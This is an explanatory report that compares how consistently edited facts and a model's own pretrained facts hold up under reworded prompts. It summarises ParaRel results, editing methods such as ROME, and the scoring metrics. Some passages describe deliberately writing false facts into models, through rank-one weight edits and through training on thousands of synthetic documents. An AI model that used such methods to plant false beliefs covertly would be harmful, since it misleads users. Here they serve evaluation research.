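# Judging edited facts against the inconsistency of a language model's own knowledge

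## Facts, rewordings and edits in language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text and learns many facts in the process. For example, it can complete "The capital of Wales is" with "Cardiff". One body of research measures how reliably a model gives such facts when the query is reworded. Another, called knowledge editing or model editing, develops ways to change single facts in a trained model, for instance to update it, correct a mistake or remove sensitive information. Editing researchers count it as a failure when the model gives the new fact under one wording but not another, although models can be inconsistent in the same way about facts that nobody has edited.

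Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, give an example from BERT-large, an unedited model from Google. They tested it on the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman from Amsterdam. The model completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in [blank]" with Amsterdam, but "Adriaan Pauw is native to [blank]" with Madagascar. It chose Luxembourg when the sentence described Pauw as a "[blank]-born person".

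In the second case, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. They tried several editing methods and had each edited model continue a few openings. After a constrained form of fine-tuning, the model continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" by mentioning scientists who develop vaccines, but it continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with the discovery of radium and radon. After MEND, a method in which an auxiliary network predicts the weight changes, the output described Curie as an expert in medicine but had him working with the physicist Henri Becquerel. After KE, a related method, one continuation attributed books on medicine to him and another attributed the discovery of polonium. In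 the printed samples, the output after plain fine-tuning and after ROME, the team's own method, kept to medicine.

The two cases are somewhat different tests. All three sentences about Pauw require the same item of information, but the openings about Curie can be continued in many ways, and someone in medicine could well have collaborated with a physicist. Meng and colleagues chose such openings because they draw a fact out indirectly, which is harder. The errors also differ, since the edited models reverted to the physics that GPT-2 XL already associated with Curie, whereas BERT had not been edited when it put Pauw in Madagascar.

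A *native fact* is one that a model learned in ordinary pretraining, like Pauw's birthplace. An *edited fact* is one that someone has deliberately written into a trained model, like Curie's career in medicine.

### Facts and the prompts that test them

Researchers on both sides write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. For example, Pauw's birthplace is written as (Adriaan Pauw, born-in, Amsterdam). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object o with a new object o′, so (Pierre Curie, area-of-work, physics) becomes (Pierre Curie, area-of-work, medicine).

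A model takes only words as input, so a tester must put a triple into words using a template, which is a sentence with a slot for the subject and a gap for the object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a widely used test on this idea. By their definition, a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can correctly fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___". Linguists call such a sentence a cloze.

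Where the gap can go depends on the type of model. BERT learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so the gap can be anywhere in the sentence. It scores each word in its vocabulary, and the tester takes the highest-scoring one. GPT models read from left to right and assign a probability to each possible next word based on the words before it, so the template has to end where the object should come, as in "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The "[blank]-born person" wording would not work in that form, since the object is in the middle of the sentence.

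Elazar and colleagues also restricted the answers to words that occur as correct objects of the relation somewhere in their data, because a model may otherwise fill a gap with a word that is good English but not a possible object, such as "tv" after "originally aired on". BERT-large therefore picked Madagascar from a list of places, which was easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. The researchers measured consistency only on relations that have a single answer per subject. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another has not contradicted itself.

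Researchers differ on what to conclude when one template retrieves a fact and another fails. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation by hand and noticed that other wordings sometimes did better and sometimes worse. They treated their scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge, since a better template might retrieve a fact that theirs had missed. On that reading, BERT-large contains the fact of Pauw's birthplace, even though two of the three templates fail to retrieve it. Elazar and colleagues set a stricter standard, consistency, which requires that a model's predictions not contradict each other across rewordings, whether or not they are correct. Researchers who edit models usually take the stricter view and expect a new fact to appear under rewordings as well as under the sentence that introduced it.

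All of this depends on what counts as a rewording. Bhagat and Hovy, in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, write that logicians require strict equivalence, while linguists accept sentences that mean approximately the same thing. They call the approximate cases quasi-paraphrases and list 25 operations that produce them. Elazar and colleagues adopt the looser definition for ParaRel, their collection of reworded templates, and this report does too. Here, a *paraphrase* is a rewording that asks for the same fact, even if its meaning is only nearly equivalent. For example, "native to" is a near-equivalent of "born in". A person could be born in one place and native to another, but being born in Amsterdam would hardly make someone native to Madagascar.

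The looseness matters more in other cases. One record in zsRE, a question-answering dataset that editing researchers often use, has a question about the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned. The reworded question is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" The English is clumsy, and launching a tank is not obviously the same as commissioning it. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) traces the dataset's rewordings to back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back. A model that gets this question wrong may be reacting to a bad paraphrase, so it would be unfair to blame an edit for the whole error.

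### Three ways to write a fact into a model

The most targeted methods change chosen weights directly. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network as a key-value store. The layer takes in a pattern that represents the subject (the key) and outputs a pattern that carries information about the subject (the value).

1. The editor computes a key k by running the subject's name through the model after various short random texts and averaging the layer's internal activity at the last piece of the name.
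2. An optimizer searches for a value v that makes the new object probable when the layer outputs it. A second term in the optimization penalizes changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that Curie does not stop being a person.
3. The editor replaces the layer's weight matrix W with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector proportional to v − Wk, the gap between the value wanted and the value the layer now gives. The result satisfies W′k = v exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense.

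The random texts vary what comes before the prompt, but the prompt that expresses the relation stays the same. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Later methods in this family handle many facts. The AlphaEdit reproducibility study, for example, edits 2,000 facts in batches of 100.

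A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on a sentence stating the new fact, adjusting the weights until the model assigns the new object a high probability after the prompt. Nothing in this procedure protects the rest of the model, so *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) studies a version that limits how far the weights may move from their old values. Meng and colleagues used a constrained version to produce the edited model that described Curie as having inspired vaccines and discovered radium.

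Synthetic document fine-tuning needs far more text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true. In one of their examples, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, then particular documents of each type, then writes and revises them. The team trains the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep it from bringing up the new fact in unrelated conversations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact when it trains models this way. The documents include news articles, textbook passages and scripts, and they take the fact for granted instead of repeating one sentence about it.

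The methods thus differ in how many wordings of the new fact the model encounters. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) similarly contrasts pretraining, which presents a fact in many different expressions, with existing editing methods, which typically confine the change to certain layers or rely on a single pattern of expression. The paper uses this difference to explain why later training erodes edited facts more easily than native ones. The difference is also a reason to expect edits to fail under rewording, since an edit made from one sentence has had much less chance to become linked to other wordings. Training on synthetic documents is closer to how a model learns its native facts.

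### How researchers score an edit

The usual measures are easiest to see on a record from CounterFact, the benchmark that Meng and colleagues built. In this record, the edit changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". This is the *base prompt*, the wording used to make an edit or, with a native fact, to test it first.

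*Efficacy* is how often edits succeed on their base prompts. The *paraphrase score*, which many papers call generalization, is how often they succeed on rewordings of those prompts. In this example there are two rewordings, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in". *Specificity* is how well an edit leaves other facts unchanged. CounterFact tests it with ten prompts about neighbors of the subject, which are other subjects for which the old object is correct. For example, the Turkish Red Crescent also has its headquarters in Ankara, and an edit that moves the university to Scotland should not change the model's answer about the Red Crescent. These three metrics are still standard, and *EngramEdit* (2026), a recent editing method, reports all of them.

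However, "succeed" has more than one meaning. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, P(o′) > P(o). An edit replacing Ankara with Glasgow would pass if Glasgow were more probable than Ankara, even if Istanbul were more probable than both and the model therefore would not answer "Glasgow". In their zsRE experiments, Meng and colleagues instead require the new object to be the model's top prediction, which is closer to how Elazar and colleagues score native facts.

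Specificity, too, is measured slightly differently from how it is described. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes it as the percentage of neighboring facts that remain unchanged after an edit. The CounterFact formula instead checks whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the neighbor's true object than to the new one, so a model can lose points for a neighbor it already had wrong before the edit. On zsRE, which uses an unrelated question, *EngramEdit* likewise measures whether the answer is correct, not whether it matches the answer before the edit.

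Meng and colleagues took CounterFact's subjects, relations and templates from ParaRel, so researchers can test native and edited facts with rewordings from the same source.

### Three possible causes of an uneven edit

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) write that an edit, in practice, changes a model's output for one prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", from an old answer to a new one, in the hope that everything else that ought to change will change too. They see three possible causes when this fails.

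The editing method may be the cause. Constrained fine-tuning on a sentence about Curie's field may have changed the model's response to that sentence and little else.

Or the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, whatever the method. If BERT-large can't give the same birthplace for Pauw across three wordings even after pretraining, a good edit to such a model might also produce inconsistent answers.

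The remaining possibility is that the model reproduces its training text without maintaining one consistent view of the world. Many authors with different opinions wrote that text, and some researchers regard language models as simulators of such authors, with no beliefs of their own. An edit does not specify which simulated author's beliefs should change. The opening "My favorite scientist is" might lead the model to simulate a different sort of author than a dry sentence about areas of work would. Hase and colleagues note that later training for truthful answers pushes models toward a single outlook, but that nobody knows how far.

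They conclude that this ambiguity makes the shortcomings of editing methods hard to diagnose. A paraphrase score alone cannot distinguish the three causes, because each of them lowers it.

To set a *native baseline*, the tester puts native facts comparable to the edited one through the same kind of rewordings and compares how often they survive. Suppose an edited fact survives six rewordings out of ten. If comparable native facts survive seven, three of the edited fact's four failures are what one would expect from this model with any fact, and only one needs to be explained by the edit. If native facts survive all ten, all four failures need to be explained by the editing method. The baseline is meant only to separate the effect of editing from inconsistency the model already had. It does not show whether the model is incapable of consistency or imitates many authors, since either would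 make native facts unsteady too.

Paraphrases suit this comparison better than questions about an edit's consequences, because a paraphrased question has a definite right answer after the edit. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, a reworded question about his field should get the answer "medicine", but it is unclear whether he would still have discovered radium. Hase and colleagues stress that even simple edits are compatible with many possible worlds, and often no one can say which of them the model should describe.

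How much an uneven edit counts against the method depends on the purpose of the edit. For an engineer who wants users to get the new answer however they ask, every failure counts, even if native facts fail just as often. The baseline failure rate of native facts then only shows how much a better editing method could be expected to gain. The baseline matters more when the question is whether the model believes the new fact. Slocum and colleagues define the depth of an implanted belief as the degree to which it behaves like genuine knowledge from pretraining, and by that definition an edit need not be steadier under rewording than the native facts around it.

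## How ParaRel measured the consistency of unedited models

BERT-large gave three different birthplaces for Adriaan Pauw when tested on ParaRel, a benchmark that Elazar and colleagues built to find out how common such contradictions are. ParaRel has 328 templates, which the paper calls patterns, for 38 relations such as born-in, capital-of and owned-by. Each relation has between 2 and 20 templates, averaging 8.63. The paper came out in 2021 and tested models from 2018 and 2019, so its scores describe the language models of that time.

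### Collecting the paraphrases

The facts come from T-REx, a large dataset that matches triples from the Wikidata database with Wikipedia text. Petroni and colleagues had already taken up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 T-REx relations for their test, LAMA. Elazar and colleagues left out three of these relations because they were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of things, then collected templates for the other 38 in four stages.

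1. They took LAMA's one handwritten template per relation as the base prompt.
2. They added rewordings from LPAQA, a collection that Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had generated automatically. They kept only the correct paraphrases.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and extracted more templates from these sentences by hand.
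4. The annotators wrote further paraphrases from their own knowledge of English.

Two more experts then went through the whole set, corrected it and discarded any template they could not agree on.

The second stage needed human filtering because Jiang and colleagues wanted templates that retrieve as many correct answers as possible, whether or not the templates mean the same thing. One of their methods finds Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and keeps the words in between. This turns "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" into a good template for birthplaces, but it also picks up phrases that express some other relation. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists a few, such as "x returned to y" for citizenship, which retrieved 43.58% of the correct answers from BERT-large, while the handwritten "x is y citizen" retrieved none. A model can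 answer those two differently without contradicting itself, because people return to countries they are not citizens of.

To check the finished set, Elazar and colleagues paired 156 of the paraphrases with their base prompts and filled in real subjects and objects. They added 61 control pairs whose templates came from different relations, then asked graduate students in natural language processing whether the two sentences in each pair were paraphrases. The students' answers matched the team's labels for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls.

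Those figures slightly overstate the paraphrases' quality. Only one student judged each pair, and the team asked students to recheck any answer that differed from its own label, to fix slips. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which checks paraphrased questions in a similar way, had at least three students judge each of 500 pairs and took the majority verdict. The ParaRel check also compared paraphrases only with the base prompt, whereas the consistency score compares every template with every other, and two paraphrases can differ more from each other than from the base prompt. Still, an error rate of around 5% would explain only a small part of the disagreement the benchmark found, which was 39% of pairs for the most consistent model.

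Most of the rewordings are minor. In a sample of 100 pairs that the students had accepted, 41 swapped in a synonym, 16 changed small words such as "of" or "who", and 10 changed the tense. The students also accepted "died in" and "expired at" as a pair. They were asked to judge whether the meaning was the same, not whether a person would write the sentence.

### Which facts and which answers count

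Elazar and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single token, or vocabulary item, in all the models they tested, which left 26,813 facts. Of the 38 relations, 31 have a single answer per subject and so count toward consistency. For the other seven, such as shares-border-with, the team made the same calculation but called the result determinism. BERT-large scored 52.9% on determinism.

Some ParaRel entries broke the single-answer rule. For example, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. They removed such entries in a cleaned version called ParaRel*.

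The lists of possible answers given to the models vary a lot in length. Jiang and colleagues counted an average of about 151 different objects per relation in LAMA, but the list for continents has only five. BERT-large's accuracy on the base prompts gives a rough idea of how much the lists help. Petroni and colleagues measured 34.2% on relations with one answer per subject when the model chose from a vocabulary of about 21,000 words, while Elazar and colleagues measured 48.1% with the lists. The two studies did not use exactly the same relations and facts, so the lists may not account for the whole difference. A model that gives inconsistent answers when choosing from a short list would very probably do so more often with the full vocabulary.

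### How the scores work

*Consistency* is the share of template pairs for which the model gives identical answers. A fact with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose four templates ask which network first aired *Seinfeld*, and a model answers NBC, NBC, NBC and ABC. Only three of the six pairs match, because the other three include ABC. Consistency is therefore 50%, although three of the four answers are the same.

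In general, if c₁ templates receive one answer, c₂ another, and so on, the consistency for that fact is

[c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

For the *Seinfeld* example this gives (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(4 × 3), which is again 50%. One stray answer lowers the score less when there are more templates. With one stray among ten, consistency is 80%. Pairwise scores are lower than most people would guess from the share of matching answers, and they don't measure the chance that a rewording leaves the usual answer in place.

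The score would still be 50% if the correct network were ABC. Elazar and colleagues measure correctness separately, as *accuracy*, the share of facts for which the model's top answer to the base prompt is right. *Consistent accuracy* combines the two requirements by counting a fact only if the model answers correctly under every template for its relation. If the *Seinfeld* base prompt is one of those the model answers with NBC, the right answer, the fact counts toward accuracy but not consistent accuracy. One miss in twenty templates excludes a fact just as twenty misses would, so relations with many templates are harder.

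The team's definition of consistency is slightly more lenient than its scoring. Under the definition, a model's answers don't contradict each other if it gives a city for one wording of a query and that city's country for another. The scoring requires answers to match exactly, so it treats Glasgow and Scotland as different answers. Both are in the list of birthplaces, as Hagström and colleagues point out.

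The published scores are averages over relations, each with equal weight. Hagström and colleagues count 53 entries for the relation between musicians and their record labels and 959 for the one for continents, so a single fact about a record label affects the scores about 18 times as much as one about a continent. Elazar and colleagues report that weighting facts equally gives similar results.

### Results for the 2021 models

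The team tested seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. RoBERTa is Facebook's version of BERT, retrained on much more text, and ALBERT is a Google design that saves memory by reusing the same weights in every layer. The "whole-word" version of BERT-large was trained to predict entire hidden words instead of fragments. The first row of the table is a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation.

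| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| BERT-large, whole-word | 48.7 | 60.9 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

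BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1%. A fact with nine templates gets that score if seven templates receive one answer and the other two share a different one. BERT-large's consistency varied widely by relation, reaching 92% on capital-of but only 44% on owned-by. Models also differed on the same relation, with consistency on original-language ranging from 52% to 90%. The overall average therefore can't serve as the unedited baseline for judging an edit. An edit to a company's owner could be as consistent as the model's other facts about ownership and still look poor next to its facts about capitals.

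Within each family, the larger model did better on all three measures. BERT beat RoBERTa, which surprised the researchers because RoBERTa was stronger on many other tasks. They suggest this happened because Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, and the extra text may have contradicted or displaced some facts. They did not test this explanation. Later models score higher, but Hagström and colleagues measured only 71% consistency for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on ParaRel*.

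Consistent accuracy is the most useful score for comparison with edits, since editing researchers also begin with a fact that the model gives on the base prompt. BERT-large answered 48.1% of base prompts correctly and gave the correct answer under every template for 29.5% of facts. Dividing the second average by the first suggests that, even without editing, only about six in ten of the facts it got right on the base prompt stayed correct under every rewording.

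At least one template retrieved the correct answer for 65.7% of the facts. Elazar and colleagues use success on any template to separate facts the model has in some form from facts it apparently lacks. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts that some template retrieved and 48.1% on facts that none did. The model's accuracy was also 48.1%, but this is a coincidence. Even on the facts that some template retrieved, its answers differed for about a third of template pairs.

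The 65.2% also includes some agreement on wrong answers. Once one template has retrieved the right answer for a fact, every pair of templates that give the same answer for that fact counts as consistent, even if that answer is wrong. Hagström and colleagues noticed this and added a stricter measure that requires both answers to be correct. On their cleaned data, the stricter measure lowered BERT-large's score for retrievable facts from 64% to 57%.

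The 48.1% for unknown facts is much higher than random guessing would produce, since two random picks from a list of 151 would match less than 1% of the time. BERT-large evidently repeated the same mistakes. For example, it named Microsoft rather than Yahoo as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger under three different templates.

Even small grammatical changes could alter a model's answer. BERT-large completed "iCloud, created by" with Google and "iCloud was created by" with Sony. To measure such cases, the researchers used a parser to trace the grammatical links between subject and object in each template. When two templates differed only in syntax, BERT-large gave the same answer for 67.5% of pairs. When they shared both syntax and choice of words, and differed only in details such as tense and word order, agreement rose to 78.7%. The seven models ranged from 67.3% to 81.1% on this easiest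 comparison. These subsets cover different templates from the full benchmark, so comparing their scores with its 61.1% doesn't show how much of the inconsistency is due to vocabulary. But loose paraphrasing does not explain why BERT-large gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs that differed only in details such as tense or word order.

### Why a constant answer scores 100%

The baseline in the first row of the table ignores the subject and always gives the answer that is most often correct for the relation. For native language, it gives the same language for every person, however the query is worded. Every pair of its answers therefore matches, and its consistency is 100%. It is right only when the most common answer is correct, so its accuracy is 23.1%. Its consistent accuracy is also 23.1%, because an answer that is right under one template is right under all of them.

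That score is possible because the data are skewed. Jiang and colleagues found that more than half of the answers for the native-language relation are "French". They also found that always giving a relation's most common answer scores 22.0% across LAMA's relations when each fact counts equally within its relation, but only 2.2% when each distinct answer counts equally.

Real models behave a little like this baseline. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with each possible answer correct equally often. The five most common correct answers for a relation cover 48% of the facts in LAMA and about 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most common predictions covered 58% of the facts in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI, so the model kept giving much the same few answers although they were now rarely right. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The team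 also tested inputs with the subject hidden, such as "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the model's answers to these correlated above 0.6 with its answers on WIKI-UNI with the subject included. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) likewise finds that always giving a prompt's default answer, such as "Christian", scores fairly well on LAMA and very poorly on WIKI-UNI.

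Some of the agreement in ParaRel may therefore come from models giving the same default answer to several wordings. Elazar and colleagues report strong correlations between accuracy and consistency, from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large, but these do not rule out that explanation. Part of the correlation follows from how the measures are defined, because when only one answer is correct, any two correct answers must match. If one answer is also much more common than others within a relation, a model that often gives that answer will score higher on both measures without knowing more about individual subjects.

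Consistent accuracy is a better safeguard, but an incomplete one. The baseline scores 23.1%, which is higher than RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-base and only 6.4 points below BERT-large. The models may well get different facts right than the baseline does, but the averages can't show this.

The experiments with training data give another example of a model that was consistent without knowing much. Elazar and colleagues tested four RoBERTa-style models trained on samples of one million to one billion tokens. The model trained on one million tokens had the lowest accuracy of the four, 11.2%, but its consistency was 37.1%, higher than the 29.8% and 31.5% of the models trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens. It was also a smaller network, so the amount of data may not explain the difference. The model trained on a billion tokens had an accuracy of 38.0% and a consistency of 50.6%.

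One remedy is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, do this in a study of a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model that has produced, say, an example of a concept later accepts it as one. If C is the observed agreement and p the agreement expected by chance, their adjusted score is

(C − p)/(1 − p),

so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. They take p from the number of options, for instance 1/2 for a yes-or-no question.

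That choice of p would barely change ParaRel's scores. With 151 possible answers, p is below 1%, so BERT-large's 61.1% would become 60.8% and the baseline would keep its perfect score. Calculating p from how often the model gives each answer across all subjects would make more sense. Suppose a model answers "French" for 60% of people and spreads its other answers thinly over many languages. Its answers for two unrelated people would then match about 36% of the time, and a raw consistency of 61.1% would fall to 39%. For the baseline, p is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, which is reasonable because the baseline's agreement contains no information about any subject.

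The same problem would arise with edited facts. If a model still gave the old answer under every wording after an edit, its consistency would be 100%. A test of editing must therefore also check which answer the model gives.

### Training a model to be consistent

Elazar and colleagues also tried to raise consistency by training BERT-base further. Ideally they would have penalized the model whenever its top answers to two templates differed. But a top answer changes in jumps, and gradient-based training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They therefore compared the full probabilities that the model assigns to the answers on the relation's list. If Qₙ is the set of probabilities after template n, the consistency loss for one fact is

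L_c = Σ over pairs n < m of [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The journal first printed the formula with two subscripts swapped, and Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) corrected the error in *Erratum*.

The total training loss was λL_c + L_MLM, which adds this consistency loss, weighted by λ, to the loss from BERT's ordinary task of predicting hidden words. The researchers tried the ordinary task on Wikipedia text and on ParaRel's templates, and the templates worked better. They trained on only three relations (original-language, named-after and original-network), used three more to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 25.

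| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Full method | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| Without the word-prediction task | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% on relations that the further training had not included, and accuracy rose slightly too. So a model's consistency on its native facts can still improve after pretraining, and training on a few relations can improve consistency on others. Training the model only to predict hidden words in the templates, without the new loss, raised consistency to 60.9%, nearly half of the improvement. Some of the original inconsistency may therefore have been unfamiliarity with sentences of this type.

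In the last row, which shows training without the word-prediction task, consistency rose to 80.8% while accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the 24.4% scored by always giving the most common answer on these 25 relations. The consistency loss doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a model can bring it to zero by giving the same probabilities for every prompt. Elazar and colleagues describe the word-prediction task as a safeguard against catastrophic forgetting, in which further training destroys what a model learned before.

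Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found a more extreme form of the same problem in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, with the same type of consistency loss. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they added a term that rewards correct answers, rewording reversed the answer to 4.4% of chest X-ray questions, down from 14.6%, and accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.2% before.

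The gains on ParaRel did not extend to ordinary question answering. Elazar and colleagues trained their more consistent BERT on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and tested it on original and reworded SQuAD questions. It did no better than standard BERT on either. Later work has studied the problem in much larger models. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, measures how much a model's accuracy varies across paraphrases of a question.

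## Consistency of unedited facts in later models

BERT-large, which scored 61.1% for consistency on ParaRel, dates from 2018. In 2023, Hagström and colleagues cleaned the data and repeated the test on models with up to 65 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as BERT-large.

ParaRel listed some facts twice. For example, it listed Audi as the producer of the Audi R8 once for a racing prototype and once for a sports car of the same name. To make ParaRel*, the researchers removed such duplicates, as well as subjects that had two different answers. They also dropped the official-language relation, because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates. These changes reduced the dataset from 31 relations and 23,097 facts to 30 relations and 21,830 facts. BERT-large scored 60% on ParaRel*, so the duplicates had hardly affected its average.

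Four of the larger models were versions of LLaMA, which Meta trained on more than a trillion tokens of text. For each wording of a query, the researchers calculated the likelihood of every answer on the relation's list and took the most likely one as the model's answer. They also tested Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages for each query and uses them to answer. The table counts a fact as known if the model answered correctly for at least one wording.

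| Model | Consistency, all facts (%) | Consistency, known facts (%) | Accuracy (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60 | 64 | 48 | 29 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 67 | 69 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 68 | 71 | 70 | 39 |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 70 | 72 | 75 | 42 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 71 | 73 | 75 | 43 |
| Atlas, 330 million | 74 | 75 | 80 | 42 |
| Atlas, 880 million | 77 | 78 | 81 | 47 |

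LLaMA's consistency rose by only about one percentage point with each doubling in size. On facts that no template retrieved, its consistency stopped improving at 50% from the 13-billion-parameter version upward.

The larger models answered more facts correctly, but it is less clear that their correct answers were more consistent. Dividing consistent accuracy by accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of correct answers on the base prompt that stayed correct under every rewording. This share is about 60% for BERT-large, 54% for the smallest LLaMA and 57% for the largest. The additional facts may be more obscure, making the answers less stable. The test format may also matter, since Hagström and colleagues caution that fill-in-the-gap sentences suit BERT better than models that process text from left to right.

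Atlas did better than any LLaMA model, but its score is not a native baseline because its answers depend on retrieved text. The smaller Atlas fell to 60% without retrieval, but it had not been trained to work that way. When every wording of a query came with the same relevant passages, consistency rose from 74% to 79%, so answers still differed for about a fifth of the pairs of wordings. Using the same irrelevant passages for every wording lowered consistency to around 60%.

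### Inconsistency that comes from the test

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from flaws in ParaRel*. Hagström and colleagues identified four features of the data that might affect consistency and compared scores with and without each.

| Feature of the data | LLaMA, 65 billion: with / without (%) | BERT-large: with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer share a word | 86 / 76 | 81 / 55 |
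| Answer sounds wrong in the sentence | 43 / 68 | 45 / 59 |
| Both templates sound wrong / neither does | 39 / 77 | 32 / 72 |
| Answer list contains overlapping options | 67 / 74 | 51 / 67 |

The first feature raises consistency because the model can copy the answer from the question. For example, it can name the maker of the Nokia N9 by copying "Nokia", however the question is worded. It could not do this for an edit that made Sony the maker.

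The other three features mostly lower the score. "Solar Mass is named after Sun" lacks an article, and "died at Edinburgh" has the wrong preposition. The citizenship template can produce "is France citizen". Language models learn which sentences sound natural as well as which are true, so an awkward sentence may push a model toward a different answer that fits the grammar better. Overlapping options, such as Christian and Christianity in the list of religions, lower the score because answers must match exactly.

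The effects can't simply be added up and subtracted from the total. For instance, the 12 relations with overlapping answers include birthplaces and professions, which may be harder than the other 18 for reasons unrelated to the overlap. The comparison of templates is better controlled because it uses the same six relations. In that comparison, LLaMA-65B gave matching answers for 77% of pairs when both templates sounded natural and 62% when only one did. The 39% for two awkward templates is much less certain because results varied enormously between relations. Nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even with natural wording. Hagström and colleagues also argue that a good model should keep its answer despite a slightly wrong preposition, as a person would.

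Punctuation can also affect a model's answers, even when it doesn't change the fact being tested. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found that removing the full stop at the end of each English sentence lowered BERT's consistency from 57% to 53% and its accuracy from 39% to 32%.

Researchers built a version of ParaRel in 46 languages. They translated the templates with five translation systems and kept the translations that at least two systems agreed on, along with those from Microsoft's system. Native speakers checked samples in 11 languages, rejecting 16% of the templates and amending another 20%. The multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R each averaged 43% consistency across the languages, while mBERT reached 53% in English. The native speakers' corrections changed the results by only a point or two in a few languages, so bad translations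 probably do not explain most of the gap.

Japanese was an exception to the low scores. mBERT's consistency in Japanese was 52%, almost the same as in English, partly because it often repeated one wrong answer. It was both consistent and correct for only 10% of pairs in Japanese, compared with 28% in English. The consistency of unedited facts in one language would therefore be a poor baseline for judging edits in another.

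### More varied paraphrases

ParaRel's templates are few and often nearly identical. To get more variety, Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the paraphrases for a new collection, ParaTrex. They gave it each relation's original template and Wikidata description and asked for 40 rewordings, including five of at most seven words and five of more than 15. After people removed ambiguous and repetitive ones, 1,526 templates remained for 40 relations, more than four times as many per relation as in ParaRel. Eleven human judges accepted 92% of the sampled paraphrases and caught 97% of the false ones mixed in with them.

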